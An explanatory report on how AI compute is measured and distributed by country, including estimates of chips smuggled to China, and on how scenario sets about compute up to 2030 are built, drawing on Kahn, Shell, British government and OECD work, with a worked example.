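# Forecasting AI compute and national capacity to 2030: how scenarios are built, calibrated and used

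## What is AI compute, and who has it now?

AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The chips are housed in data centres, large buildings that supply them with power and cooling. Companies order chips and start on data centres years before they can use them, and the power lines and substations that feed a large site often take longer still. A government or grid operator that wants a certain capacity in 2030 therefore has to commit to much of it now, without knowing how much compute the world will have by then or where it will be. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that if Europe decided in 2026 to host a larger share of the world's AI compute, most of the extra capacity would come online in 2030 or 2031.

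Forecasts of AI compute in 2030 have to start from an estimate of current compute, and those estimates vary. Estimates of China's share of the world total range from just over 5% to about 11%, and a simple count of chips gives 18%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the estimators chose to count.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 at about $34,000, is the usual reference point. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose public databases supply many of the figures in this field.

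Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. Huawei has its own manufacturing chain. The others all rely on TSMC to make their chips, and it does most of its manufacturing in Taiwan. TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast, stacked memory beside it.

Training a model means passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do either job, and developers move capacity between the two. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training.

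Annual output, the compute that manufacturers produce in a year, also differs from the installed stock, which is all the compute in service at a given date. The stock tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. When the stock grows this fast, a country's share of it can shift quickly if its share of new chips changes.

### Four units

The most direct measure is operations per second. An H100 has a theoretical peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses as its standard. ("8-bit" describes the precision of the numbers.) Totals in this unit run to more than twenty digits, so most analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips.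 Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100e.

The conversion relies on manufacturers' specifications, and chips with the same rated speed can differ in memory and software quality. Epoch AI considers it most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the bottleneck. Inference often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. A planner who used H100e alone to estimate capacity for these services would have missed much of that growth.

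Gigawatts (GW) measure compute by the power it can draw. Grid planners need this unit, but it has at least three versions. The narrowest adds up the rated power of the chips. IT power covers whole servers and networking equipment. Facility power also includes cooling and other building loads, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Companies do not always specify which version they mean. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that this is IT power. The figure would equal about 1.7 million H100e if it is IT power, but just over 1 million if it is facility power.

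Company accounts are in dollars, the hardest unit to convert into computing capacity. Epoch AI's cost figures multiply the number of chips by an average purchase price, leaving out servers and buildings. For Google's own chips, the price is what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which is lower than what an outside customer would pay. Prices also change faster than the other units. The H100 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's 2016 flagship. Buyers under export controls also pay more per unit of computation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with US rules. These chips amounted to about 220,000 H100e, at roughly $80,000 per H100e, more than twice the H100's launch price.

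Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, shows how the units relate. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has about 700,000 H100e, 1.1 GW of site power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. Multiplying the number of H100e by the H100's speed gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. The campus has about 1.6 kilowatts of power capacity and $50,000 in capital costs per H100e. Neither ratio holds everywhere, because New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's newer ones.

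### How much exists

The firmest world total is for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales by that date at about 20 million H100e. Not all of those chips were running, because delivery, installation and testing take weeks or months. About 16 million H100e were in operation if the typical lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. Estimates go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, gave a total of over 15 million.

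To reach such totals, Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report, divides it among chip models and uses estimated prices to convert it into numbers of chips. It estimates Google's volumes largely from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips. The evidence for Amazon is thinner, and the visible size of its data centres mainly provides a lower bound. In most of the resulting 90% intervals, the top is about twice the bottom. The database counts chips as they are delivered and omits some smaller designers. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference so far because most of the stock is so new.

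Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. OpenAI's fleet allows a rough check of this against the figure of 20 million H100e. Its 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100e imply about 1.1 kW of IT power per H100e. At that rate, 20 million H100e would need about 22 GW, or 24 to 37 GW with building loads included, depending on the buildings' efficiency. The two estimates are compatible if the 30 GW covers nearly all the chips sold, not only those already running.

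Figures for 2026 are less direct. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, with a combined 12 million H100e, or about 27% of the world's deployed compute. This implies a world total of 44 million H100e, which is probably too high because the 12 million includes sites still under construction. Sales were about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and new capacity has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, cumulative sales reached about 31 million H100e by the end of June 2026. The stock has certainly kept growing since then. Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100e in the third quarter, equal to a tenth of all sales worldwide through the end of 2025.

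### Where chips stand, who owns them and who uses them

Suppose Microsoft owns a data centre in Norway and rents its chips to a German company. The compute is Norwegian by location, American by ownership and German by use, and a table of national shares can use any of these definitions. "National capacity" conventionally means compute located in a country. Location is what matters for the country's grid and, largely, for its power to regulate, while ownership matters more for who collects the profits and decides on expansion.

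The gap between location and ownership can be wide. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps countries' positions across the AI supply chain, from materials to services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through companies headquartered there and four through operations on its territory. These figures count supply-chain roles, not compute, but for compute too, neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in a country are enough to establish that the government has control.

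#### Ownership

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chips in the sales database among the companies that hold them. Custom chips are easy to assign, since Google owned its TPUs and Amazon its Trainiums through 2025. Nvidia's chips are harder, because the company has said repeatedly that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue but has not named their individual shares. Epoch AI fills these in from analysts' estimates and tests them against each buyer's capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings). For example, analysts' figures for 2024 gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that share had stayed flat in 2025, Nvidia chips would have been a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure even though Meta was investing heavily in AI that year. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to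 about 13%.

On this basis, Epoch AI calculated that five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google led with around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. That figure includes Huawei's chips and legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD, but not smuggled chips or capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

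#### Location

The large data centres in Epoch AI's count hold only about a quarter of the world's AI chips, so customs records currently give a fuller picture of where the chips are. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan, so most of them cross a border to reach their users and appear in trade statistics. Epoch AI combines these statistics with data on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, published on 27 October 2026, reports that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The rest of the world has the remaining 18% or so. Europe 2031 puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from the 6–7% that analysts reported for early 2025.

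A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. The report wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its details call for some caution, but a rising American share is consistent with the ownership data.

Customs records list a chip's declared destination, which may not be its final one. Chips that enter Malaysia legally and leave covertly still appear in those records as being in Malaysia.

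#### Use

Epoch AI estimates compute use for five developers, all American or American-owned. For OpenAI, it starts from the company's own power disclosure, works out which Nvidia chips were on sale when each block of capacity came online, divides the power among them and adds up their speeds. This method gives 1.74 million H100e. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on rented compute, $16.3 billion in 2025, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. The known size of the Amazon sites that serve Anthropic is consistent with that figure.

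| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they use. Google's fleet is about three times the size of what its DeepMind laboratory uses, and the rest goes to cloud customers and products such as search. Contracts can also shift use between companies, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI (now part of SpaceX) had built for itself.

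Of the three measures, use is the least developed for countries. Even a good estimate of each developer's use would not settle which country to attribute it to, because about half of OpenAI's compute goes to inference, much of it for customers outside the United States.

### China's share

The estimates for China look contradictory until their bases stand next to them.

| Basis | Source | Date | China | United States |
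|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership, in H100e, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI | End of 2025 | Just over 5% | 71% for five hyperscalers alone |
| Ownership, in GW | Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's data | 2026 | 11–11.5% | Not given |
| Location, by computing power since 2022 | Epoch AI | October 2026 | About 10% | 72% |
| Location, by number of chips | 何 | October 2026 | About 18% | Not given |

The first two rows describe the same chips. China's share doubles when the unit changes from H100e to gigawatts because its chips need more electricity for the same computing power, and the two percentages are enough to work out how much more. Take a world with 20 million H100e and 30 GW. China has 5% of the first, or 1 million H100e, and 11.5% of the second, or 3.45 GW, which comes to 3.45 kilowatts per H100e. Everyone else has 19 million H100e and 26.55 GW, or 1.40 kilowatts each. The ratio is about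 2.5. The assumed world totals cancel out, as the general formula shows, where *g* is the share in gigawatts and *h* the share in H100e:

ratio = [*g* / (1 − *g*)] ÷ [*h* / (1 − *h*)] = (0.115 / 0.885) ÷ (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 2.5

The ratio is sensitive to rounding, and falls to 2.2 if "just over 5%" means 5.5%. It is also an average across different chips, including Huawei's Ascend chips and the slower models that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so it does not measure the efficiency of any one of them. The gigawatt share is relevant to a grid operator in China, but it would mislead anyone comparing how large a model each country could train.

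Chip counts exaggerate China's position for a similar reason. If China has 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power, its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere.

The gap between 5% by ownership and 10% by location needs a different explanation, since both figures are measured in computing power. Timing does not explain it, because the customs figure runs into 2026, when the American share was rising, which should have lowered China's share. Coverage may account for part of it. Huawei is the only Chinese designer included in the ownership estimate, and its output was small beside Nvidia's, but others such as Cambricon also make AI chips. Pilz and co-authors' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gave China 15%, but from a sample with only 10–20% of the world's AI compute. The largest known omission from the ownership figure is smuggling.

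### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *Diversion and resale*, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had still brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Since no one can count these chips directly, Epoch AI estimated the number from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

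On the export side, indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 contain allegations about roughly 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of this total. One, against employees of the server maker Supermicro, involves about 141,000 H100e. The other concerns a gap of about 111,000 H100e between what Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported and what Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption is that about a quarter of all diversion has been detected, based on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

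At the Chinese end, reporters have found dozens of dealers who sell banned chips more or less openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024, 20 to 200 in 2025) by a typical annual volume for each, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. The resulting median is 700,000 H100e, with an upper bound of 2.3 million. The headline figure is a weighted average of the two simulations, with more weight on the export side, where the individual cases are better documented.

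The detection rate is the weakest point. Epoch AI's main text gives it a range of 10% to 80%, a note to the same report says 10% to 60%, and the total changes severalfold from one end of either range to the other. Averaging the two simulations also narrows the final interval. Because both use several of the same cases and press reports, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range. Other estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter *ChinaTalk* extended that work and reached a total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI borrowed its method for counting vendors. Epoch AI reached a higher total mainly because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models.

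Trade statistics provide separate evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024–25. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would correspond to about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone. Mismatched trade records can have innocent causes, but a gap this large makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look less likely than the middle.

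Smuggled chips do not add to the world total, because Nvidia already counted them as sales to other buyers. Including them only shifts compute from another country's total to China's. By the end of 2025, legal imports and domestic production had given China about 1.1 million H100e. Adding the median smuggling estimate brings that to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide, with an interval of 7% to 14%. The median is close to the 10% from customs data, but both estimates have wide error bars, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. Chinese companies also rent compute in data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit. Neither the ownership nor the smuggling estimate includes this rented compute, so China's share by use is higher than its share by ownership, by an unknown amount.

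## What is a scenario, and how is a set of them built?

Statements about AI compute in 2030 come in three kinds that can look alike on the page. Take the world's installed stock at the end of that year. Buyers had taken delivery of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the recent growth of about 2.5-fold a year held through 2026, the total is now close to 50 million, of which 30 million shipped this year. From that starting point an analyst could write any of the following (the numbers are only illustrations):

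- Forecast: there is a 60% chance that the stock will exceed 400 million H100e at the end of 2030.
- Projection: if annual output grows by 60% a year from 30 million H100e, and no chips retire, the stock will reach 494 million at the end of 2030.
- Scenario: memory makers fall behind their orders in 2027, the US government reserves scarce chips for domestic buyers, and the world ends 2030 with 243 million H100e, four-fifths of them in the United States.

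The arithmetic behind the last two is the same. With *g* as the yearly growth factor of output,

stock at the end of 2030 = 50 + 30 × (*g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴) million H100e,

which gives 494 million for *g* = 1.6 and 243 million for *g* = 1.2.

Anyone can check the forecast against the outcome in January 2031. The projection's 60% annual growth in output is an assumption, not a prediction, so a lower outcome would refute the assumption but leave the calculation intact. A planner uses the scenario to examine how a plan would fare if events went that way, and it can be useful even if they never do. Problems usually start when someone quotes a projection without stating its assumptions.

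### From Kahn to Wack

Herman Kahn gave the word "scenario" its modern use while he was analysing nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. Until then it had meant the synopsis of a play or film. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts how Kahn laid out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union to convince the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. Kahn insisted that the paths were hypothetical, and he saw no use for probabilities.

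Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". His main argument for writing scenarios out was that analysts who keep to abstractions never have to settle who does what and when. Since no particular set of details seems worth the trouble, they work out none. Kahn thought even a few arbitrarily chosen cases would help, because they give analysts a feel for the points where a decision determines which way events go. He valued plausibility but warned against considering only the most probable futures, since many real events would have looked implausible in advance. He also conceded that scenarios may give little or no help with the possibilities they leave out.

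Two corporate planners later approached Kahn's Hudson Institute to find out whether the method would work for business. The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell became the method's best-known corporate user. Pierre Wack, an economist and former magazine editor, developed Shell's version with his colleague Edward Newland.

Wack (1985) reports in *Scenarios* that his first attempt, at Shell's French subsidiary, crossed two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national companies. The four resulting scenarios were of little help because the strategies they suggested were obvious and contradicted one another. Wack later called such sets "first-generation" scenarios. They put numbers on uncertainties that everyone already knows about, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and give managers no basis for judgement. A set of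 compute scenarios that offered only 243 or 494 million H100e in 2030 would have the same fault.

His remedy was to separate the uncertain from the "predetermined", meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the towns downstream can expect a flood on a known timetable. Wack's team looked for the equivalent in oil by studying the producer countries one at a time. None had both ample reserves and the capacity to spend the income from pumping them quickly. Saudi Arabia would do better to leave oil in the ground than to earn money it could not use. The team concluded that supply would tighten whatever the consuming countries wanted. For AI compute, the closest thing to a predetermined element is probably the lead time of power lines and large data centres, which already limits what can open in the next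 two or three years.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented Shell's top managers with a new set of scenarios. In one, which the team called "three miracles", oil supply grew smoothly to meet demand. This required large discoveries in every oil province at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves to meet consumers' demand, and no war or accident in a system without spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff estimated a 30% chance of sufficient discoveries in each province. If there were only three provinces and their discoveries were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3³, or under 3%. Wack included the scenario to show managers what their existing plans depended on.

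Even so, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. He concluded that managers decide within a mental model of how their business works, and that a document about the future has no effect until that model changes. From then on he judged scenarios by whether they changed it. According to a 2013 history in Harvard Business Review, Shell's scenario work "has never really been about predicting the future".

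The evidence that this worked is weaker than its fame suggests. Shell's management was ready for an oil crisis, though the 1972 scenarios placed it in 1975 and it came in autumn 1973. But this is one company's experience, as told by the man who ran the exercise, and it doesn't show how Shell would have done without scenarios.

### Four ways of building a set

Scholars classify scenario methods in many ways, and Hughes's review of the field lists at least ten earlier works. Four approaches are common in work on AI.

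A workshop built around two uncertainties produces four scenarios, as in Wack's French experiment. Participants list the forces that could shape the outcome and pick the two that matter most and are hardest to foresee. They then take two possible outcomes for each force and write a story for each of the four combinations. The method is popular partly because most people can keep four scenarios in mind. But the choice of forces largely determines what the scenarios cover. If they are built on chip output and export policy, they will leave out late grid connections unless someone adds them.

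Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. Analysts list the possible outcomes of each one, generate every combination, and remove those that are inconsistent. With *n* uncertainties and *k* outcomes for each, there are *k*ⁿ combinations, so six uncertainties with five outcomes each give 15,625. Because this is too many to check one by one, analysts compare outcomes two at a time. The same six uncertainties involve only 375 pairs, and each incompatible pair eliminates all 625 combinations that contain it. Pairwise comparison misses combinations in which every pair of outcomes is compatible but three or more together are not.

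Numerical cases keep a model's equations fixed and vary its inputs. Running the formula above with growth factors of 1.2 and 1.6 is a very small example. Readers can trace every number back to an assumption, which no other approach allows as well. The weakness is that the equations stay the same even in futures where they should change. For example, the formula gives a result for a growth factor of 3 even if no one could pay for the chips or power them.

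Some authors instead write a single dated story, sometimes with branches at the decisive moments. *AI 2027* and *Europe 2031* are examples. To date the events, the author has to decide their order, and readers can check the story as time passes. The drawback is that most of the effort goes into one path.

Many projects mix these approaches. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) took ideas for its AI scenarios from a RAND exercise, Shell's 2025 energy scenarios, and the Shared Socio-economic Pathways that climate researchers use. The RAND exercise ties clusters of new capabilities to military and geopolitical contingencies, while Shell's scenarios combine a quantitative energy model with narratives.

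### The British government's scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science has published two sets of AI scenarios for 2030, and its method is an example of morphological analysis. The team built the first set in 2023, partly to inform that November's AI Safety Summit, and released it as *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts from universities, industry and government took part.

The team used desk research and workshops to identify 27 sub-uncertainties, including market structure, self-improving AI and compute constraints. It then grouped them into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitical context.

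Next, the team reduced each uncertainty to two plausible extremes for 2030. It called this "an unrealistically binary simplification" but needed it to keep the numbers manageable. On the access axis, one extreme combined ownership by big technology companies with a constrained supply of chips, and the other combined many small developers with an unconstrained supply, so no combination could pair plentiful chips with a few large owners. Yet the world has since moved roughly toward that pairing, as both the stock of compute and the share owned by five American hyperscalers have grown.

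Five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked whether each of the 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different uncertainties was plausible. Rejecting a pair removes the eight combinations that contain it, and 13 combinations survived. Experts then voted for the ones they considered sufficiently diverse and interesting, which left five.

In the last step, the team wrote a full narrative for each remaining scenario and restored the complexity it had removed earlier. The finished scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on each axis, including middle scores such as the 3 for capability in "AI 'Wild West'".

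The vote favoured variety, so the number of scenarios that share a feature doesn't indicate how likely that feature is. The five selected scenarios also score only 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 on global cooperation, so a policymaker who tested a plan against all of them would not have tested it against close cooperation, one of the two extremes on that axis.

#### What changed in June 2026

The second edition, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), appeared on 15 June 2026. The team kept the basic method but separated labour displacement from adoption, making six critical uncertainties. It also moved constraints, including compute, from the access axis to the capability axis, so a scenario can now combine plentiful chips with access limited to a few. Six uncertainties with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the team seems to have revised the earlier five scenarios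 instead of making a new selection. It rewrote every narrative, merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" into "Take-Off", and added "Augmented Growth", a more favourable future that scores 5 on cooperation, which fills the gap in the first set.

Compute plays a part in all five narratives, though a different one in each.

| Scenario | Capability score | Part played by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | Shortages help to slow AI progress after 2028 but do not limit adoption |
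| Open Frontier | 1 | Conflict in East Asia and export controls restrict supply, and businesses turn to models that need less compute |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Demand outruns grids and data centres, so organisations must choose where to use AI |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | Supply grows worldwide, but energy prices and planning rules hold it back in Britain, which relies on European cloud providers |
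| Take-Off | 5 | Shortages place some limits on adoption |

The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same capability score, and compute is short in both, but the reasons differ. A government could respond to the shortage in Open Frontier by diversifying its suppliers, but that would do little in Slow Burn, where the limits of current AI designs and a lack of specialised data also hold back progress.

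None of the narratives quantifies these shortages in chips or gigawatts. The evidence section does say that the performance of leading clusters of AI chips has doubled every 10 months since 2020, and that by 2028 clusters could be up to about 20 times as powerful as "today's". These figures are consistent only if "today" is earlier than the publication date. At that rate, performance would grow roughly eightfold from June 2026 to the end of 2028, and a 20-fold increase would take 43 months. The baseline is probably 2024 or 2025, so applying the 20-fold estimate to the clusters of mid-2026 would overstate performance in 2028 by a factor of more than two.

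The Government Office for Science says that its scenarios with more adoption and job displacement assume continued exponential growth in the total computing power of AI chips, and it recommends further modelling of whether technical constraints would allow this growth. A department can use the scenarios as they are to think about dependence on foreign cloud providers, but a grid operator would first have to add numbers to them.

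### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (February 2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The paper varies essentially only the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Each trajectory has a narrative, a list of possible causes and a numerical rule. The rule sets how long a task AI systems can complete at least half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

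| Trajectory | Rule for task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Compute as a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at double the 2025 length | 4 hours | Developers may hit limits on scaling compute |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Investment, infrastructure and energy become bottlenecks |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Scaling meets no substantial limit before 2030 |
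| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | Scaling continues, and AI speeds up its own development |

Small differences between the rules compound into large differences in outcome. The doubling time for software tasks was about seven months, and mid-2030 is about 57 months after the evidence cutoff of October 2025. At a constant pace ("continues"), that is enough time for eight doublings. If each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before ("slows"), the fourth is complete at month 43 and the fifth not until month 63. The result is a twelvefold gap between the two scenarios by mid-2030. Scenarios of chip output that differ only in their growth rate diverge in the same way.

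Numbers also make it easier to see when a scenario has gone out of date. In the stalled trajectory, AI systems complete four-hour software tasks in 2030. According to the Government Office for Science, which cites the AI evaluator METR, leading models could already handle 12-hour tasks in February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Progress could still plateau, but only at a higher level than this trajectory assumes.

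The British and OECD sets both include scenarios in which AI progress broadly slows, continues or accelerates. Only the OECD set includes one in which progress stops. Even the lowest capability score in the British set means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The agreement on the other three paths is weak confirmation, because the two sets were not developed independently. The British team thanks Hamish Hobbs, the OECD paper's lead author, as an outside expert, and the OECD interviewed a researcher from the UK's AI Security Institute, which helped produce the British scenarios.

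Both sets also have a limitation for compute planners, because they treat compute mainly as something that speeds up or slows down AI progress. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs with 10,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 will be feasible by 2030, with power beginning to limit further growth around then. They do not estimate how much compute the world would have in each trajectory or where it would be located. Neither set assigns likelihoods to its scenarios.

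### A worked example for compute

A set built for compute itself can start with three uncertainties and two outcomes for each.

- Chip output grows fast, by 60% a year from 2027 to 2030, or slowly, by 20% a year because memory and packaging are scarce.
- US export policy is open, with licences for most countries other than China, or tight, with caps on sales to nearly every country.
- New data centres are concentrated, so that the United States hosts 80% of the world's compute at the end of 2030, or dispersed, so that it hosts 50%.

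Even the fast case is well below the recent trend. If compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, it would reach nearly 2 billion H100e in 2030. That much compute would need almost 800 GW, even if newer chips brought the average down to 0.4 kilowatts per H100e, including cooling and other building loads, from about 1.6 kilowatts at Amazon's New Carlisle campus. The total for all the world's AI data centres was roughly 30 GW at the start of 2026. The fast case needs about 200 GW and the slow case about 100 GW.

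| | Chip output | Export policy | Siting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Open | Concentrated | Keep |
| 2 | Fast | Open | Dispersed | Keep |
| 3 | Fast | Tight | Concentrated | Keep |
| 4 | Fast | Tight | Dispersed | Strike out |
| 5 | Slow | Open | Concentrated | Keep |
| 6 | Slow | Open | Dispersed | Strike out |
| 7 | Slow | Tight | Concentrated | Keep |
| 8 | Slow | Tight | Dispersed | Strike out |

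Rows 4 and 8 fail because tight export caps and dispersed siting are incompatible. If the United States has 72% of the stock now, other countries have about 14 million H100e. To reach half of the world total in the fast case, they would need another 233 million in four years. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, so a cap on their exports would rule this out unless China or another producer could supply the chips instead. By the end of 2025, China had obtained only about 1.1 million H100e from domestic production and legal imports.

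The case against row 6 is weaker. When chips are scarce, American hyperscalers can outbid most foreign buyers, and they have less reason to build abroad because the US grid has fewer chips to power. Dispersal to 50% then looks unlikely but not impossible. The same argument applies to row 8, so it fails on both counts.

Five combinations remain. The two below, rows 2 and 7, differ on all three uncertainties. They have names because Wack regretted that his 1972 scenarios had no names to convey what drove them.

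In the **Overflow** scenario, chip makers raise annual output from 30 million H100e in 2026 to 197 million in 2030. American utilities cannot connect new sites at that pace, and by late 2027 finished chips are waiting for power. The US government still licenses exports to most countries, so cloud companies send the chips to places that can connect them sooner, such as the Gulf states, Scandinavia and South-East Asia. Governments there speed up permits to attract more. The American share of new compute falls from 78% in the first half of 2026 to an average of 48% from 2027 to 2030. By the end of the decade, half of the world's 494 million H100e are outside the United States.

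In **Rationing**, makers of high-bandwidth memory fall behind their orders in 2027, and annual chip output reaches only 62 million H100e in 2030. Prices rise, and American buyers complain that scarce chips are leaving the country. In 2028 the US government caps exports to nearly every country. New data centres in Europe and the Gulf open partly empty, and their owners postpone the next ones. American utilities keep up with demand because they have less AI compute to supply than in Overflow. At the end of 2030, the world has 243 million H100e, of which the United States has 80%.

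| End of 2030 | Overflow | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| World stock (million H100e) | 494 | 243 |
| In the United States (million H100e) | 247 | 194 |
| In all other countries (million H100e) | 247 | 49 |
| Power for whole data centres, United States (GW) | 99 | 78 |
| Power for whole data centres, elsewhere (GW) | 99 | 19 |

The United States has 27% more compute in Overflow than in Rationing, while the rest of the world has five times as much. The doubling of the world total accounts for a little less than half of that fivefold gap in multiplicative terms, and the rise in the share outside the United States from 20% to 50% accounts for the rest. A ministry in Europe or Asia that studied only the world total would therefore miss more than half of the uncertainty it faces.

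### What a narrative adds to a table, and what it hides

The table of eight combinations treats export policy as either on or off. In Rationing, the shortage leads to the caps. A planner who accepts that order would watch memory supply for early warning of a change in trade policy, but a planner using only the table would have no reason to. The order of events also matters for power. If chip output jumped to 100 million H100e in 2027 and then stayed flat, the stock in 2030 would be 450 million, not far from the fast case. But a grid operator would face the rush of connection requests three years earlier, and might build for growth that had already stopped.

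Writing the story also shows how the factors interact. Late grid connections push data centres abroad only if export policy allows the chips to go there too. With tight caps, the same delays would leave chips idle in the United States and eventually reduce orders, which puts row 3 in some doubt. The pairwise test did not detect this problem because it arises only when fast output, tight caps and a slow grid occur together.

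A narrative also has to explain why its actors act as they do. Wack's team asked what it would do in Iran's place and concluded that, with reserves set to run down, it too would want higher prices and perhaps lower production. Overflow likewise explains why foreign governments speed up permits. A numerical model that held permit times constant would leave out this response.

The same fluency makes gaps easy to miss. "New data centres open partly empty" could mean that 10% or 60% of the floor space is unused, and the difference would decide whether their owners went bankrupt. The British scenarios are similarly vague wherever they mention "compute constraints". The numbers in the two stories above also assume an unstated average of 0.4 kilowatts per H100e. At 0.8 kilowatts, Overflow would need about 400 GW worldwide, and its American sites alone would need about 200 GW, which is the worldwide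 total at 0.4 kilowatts.

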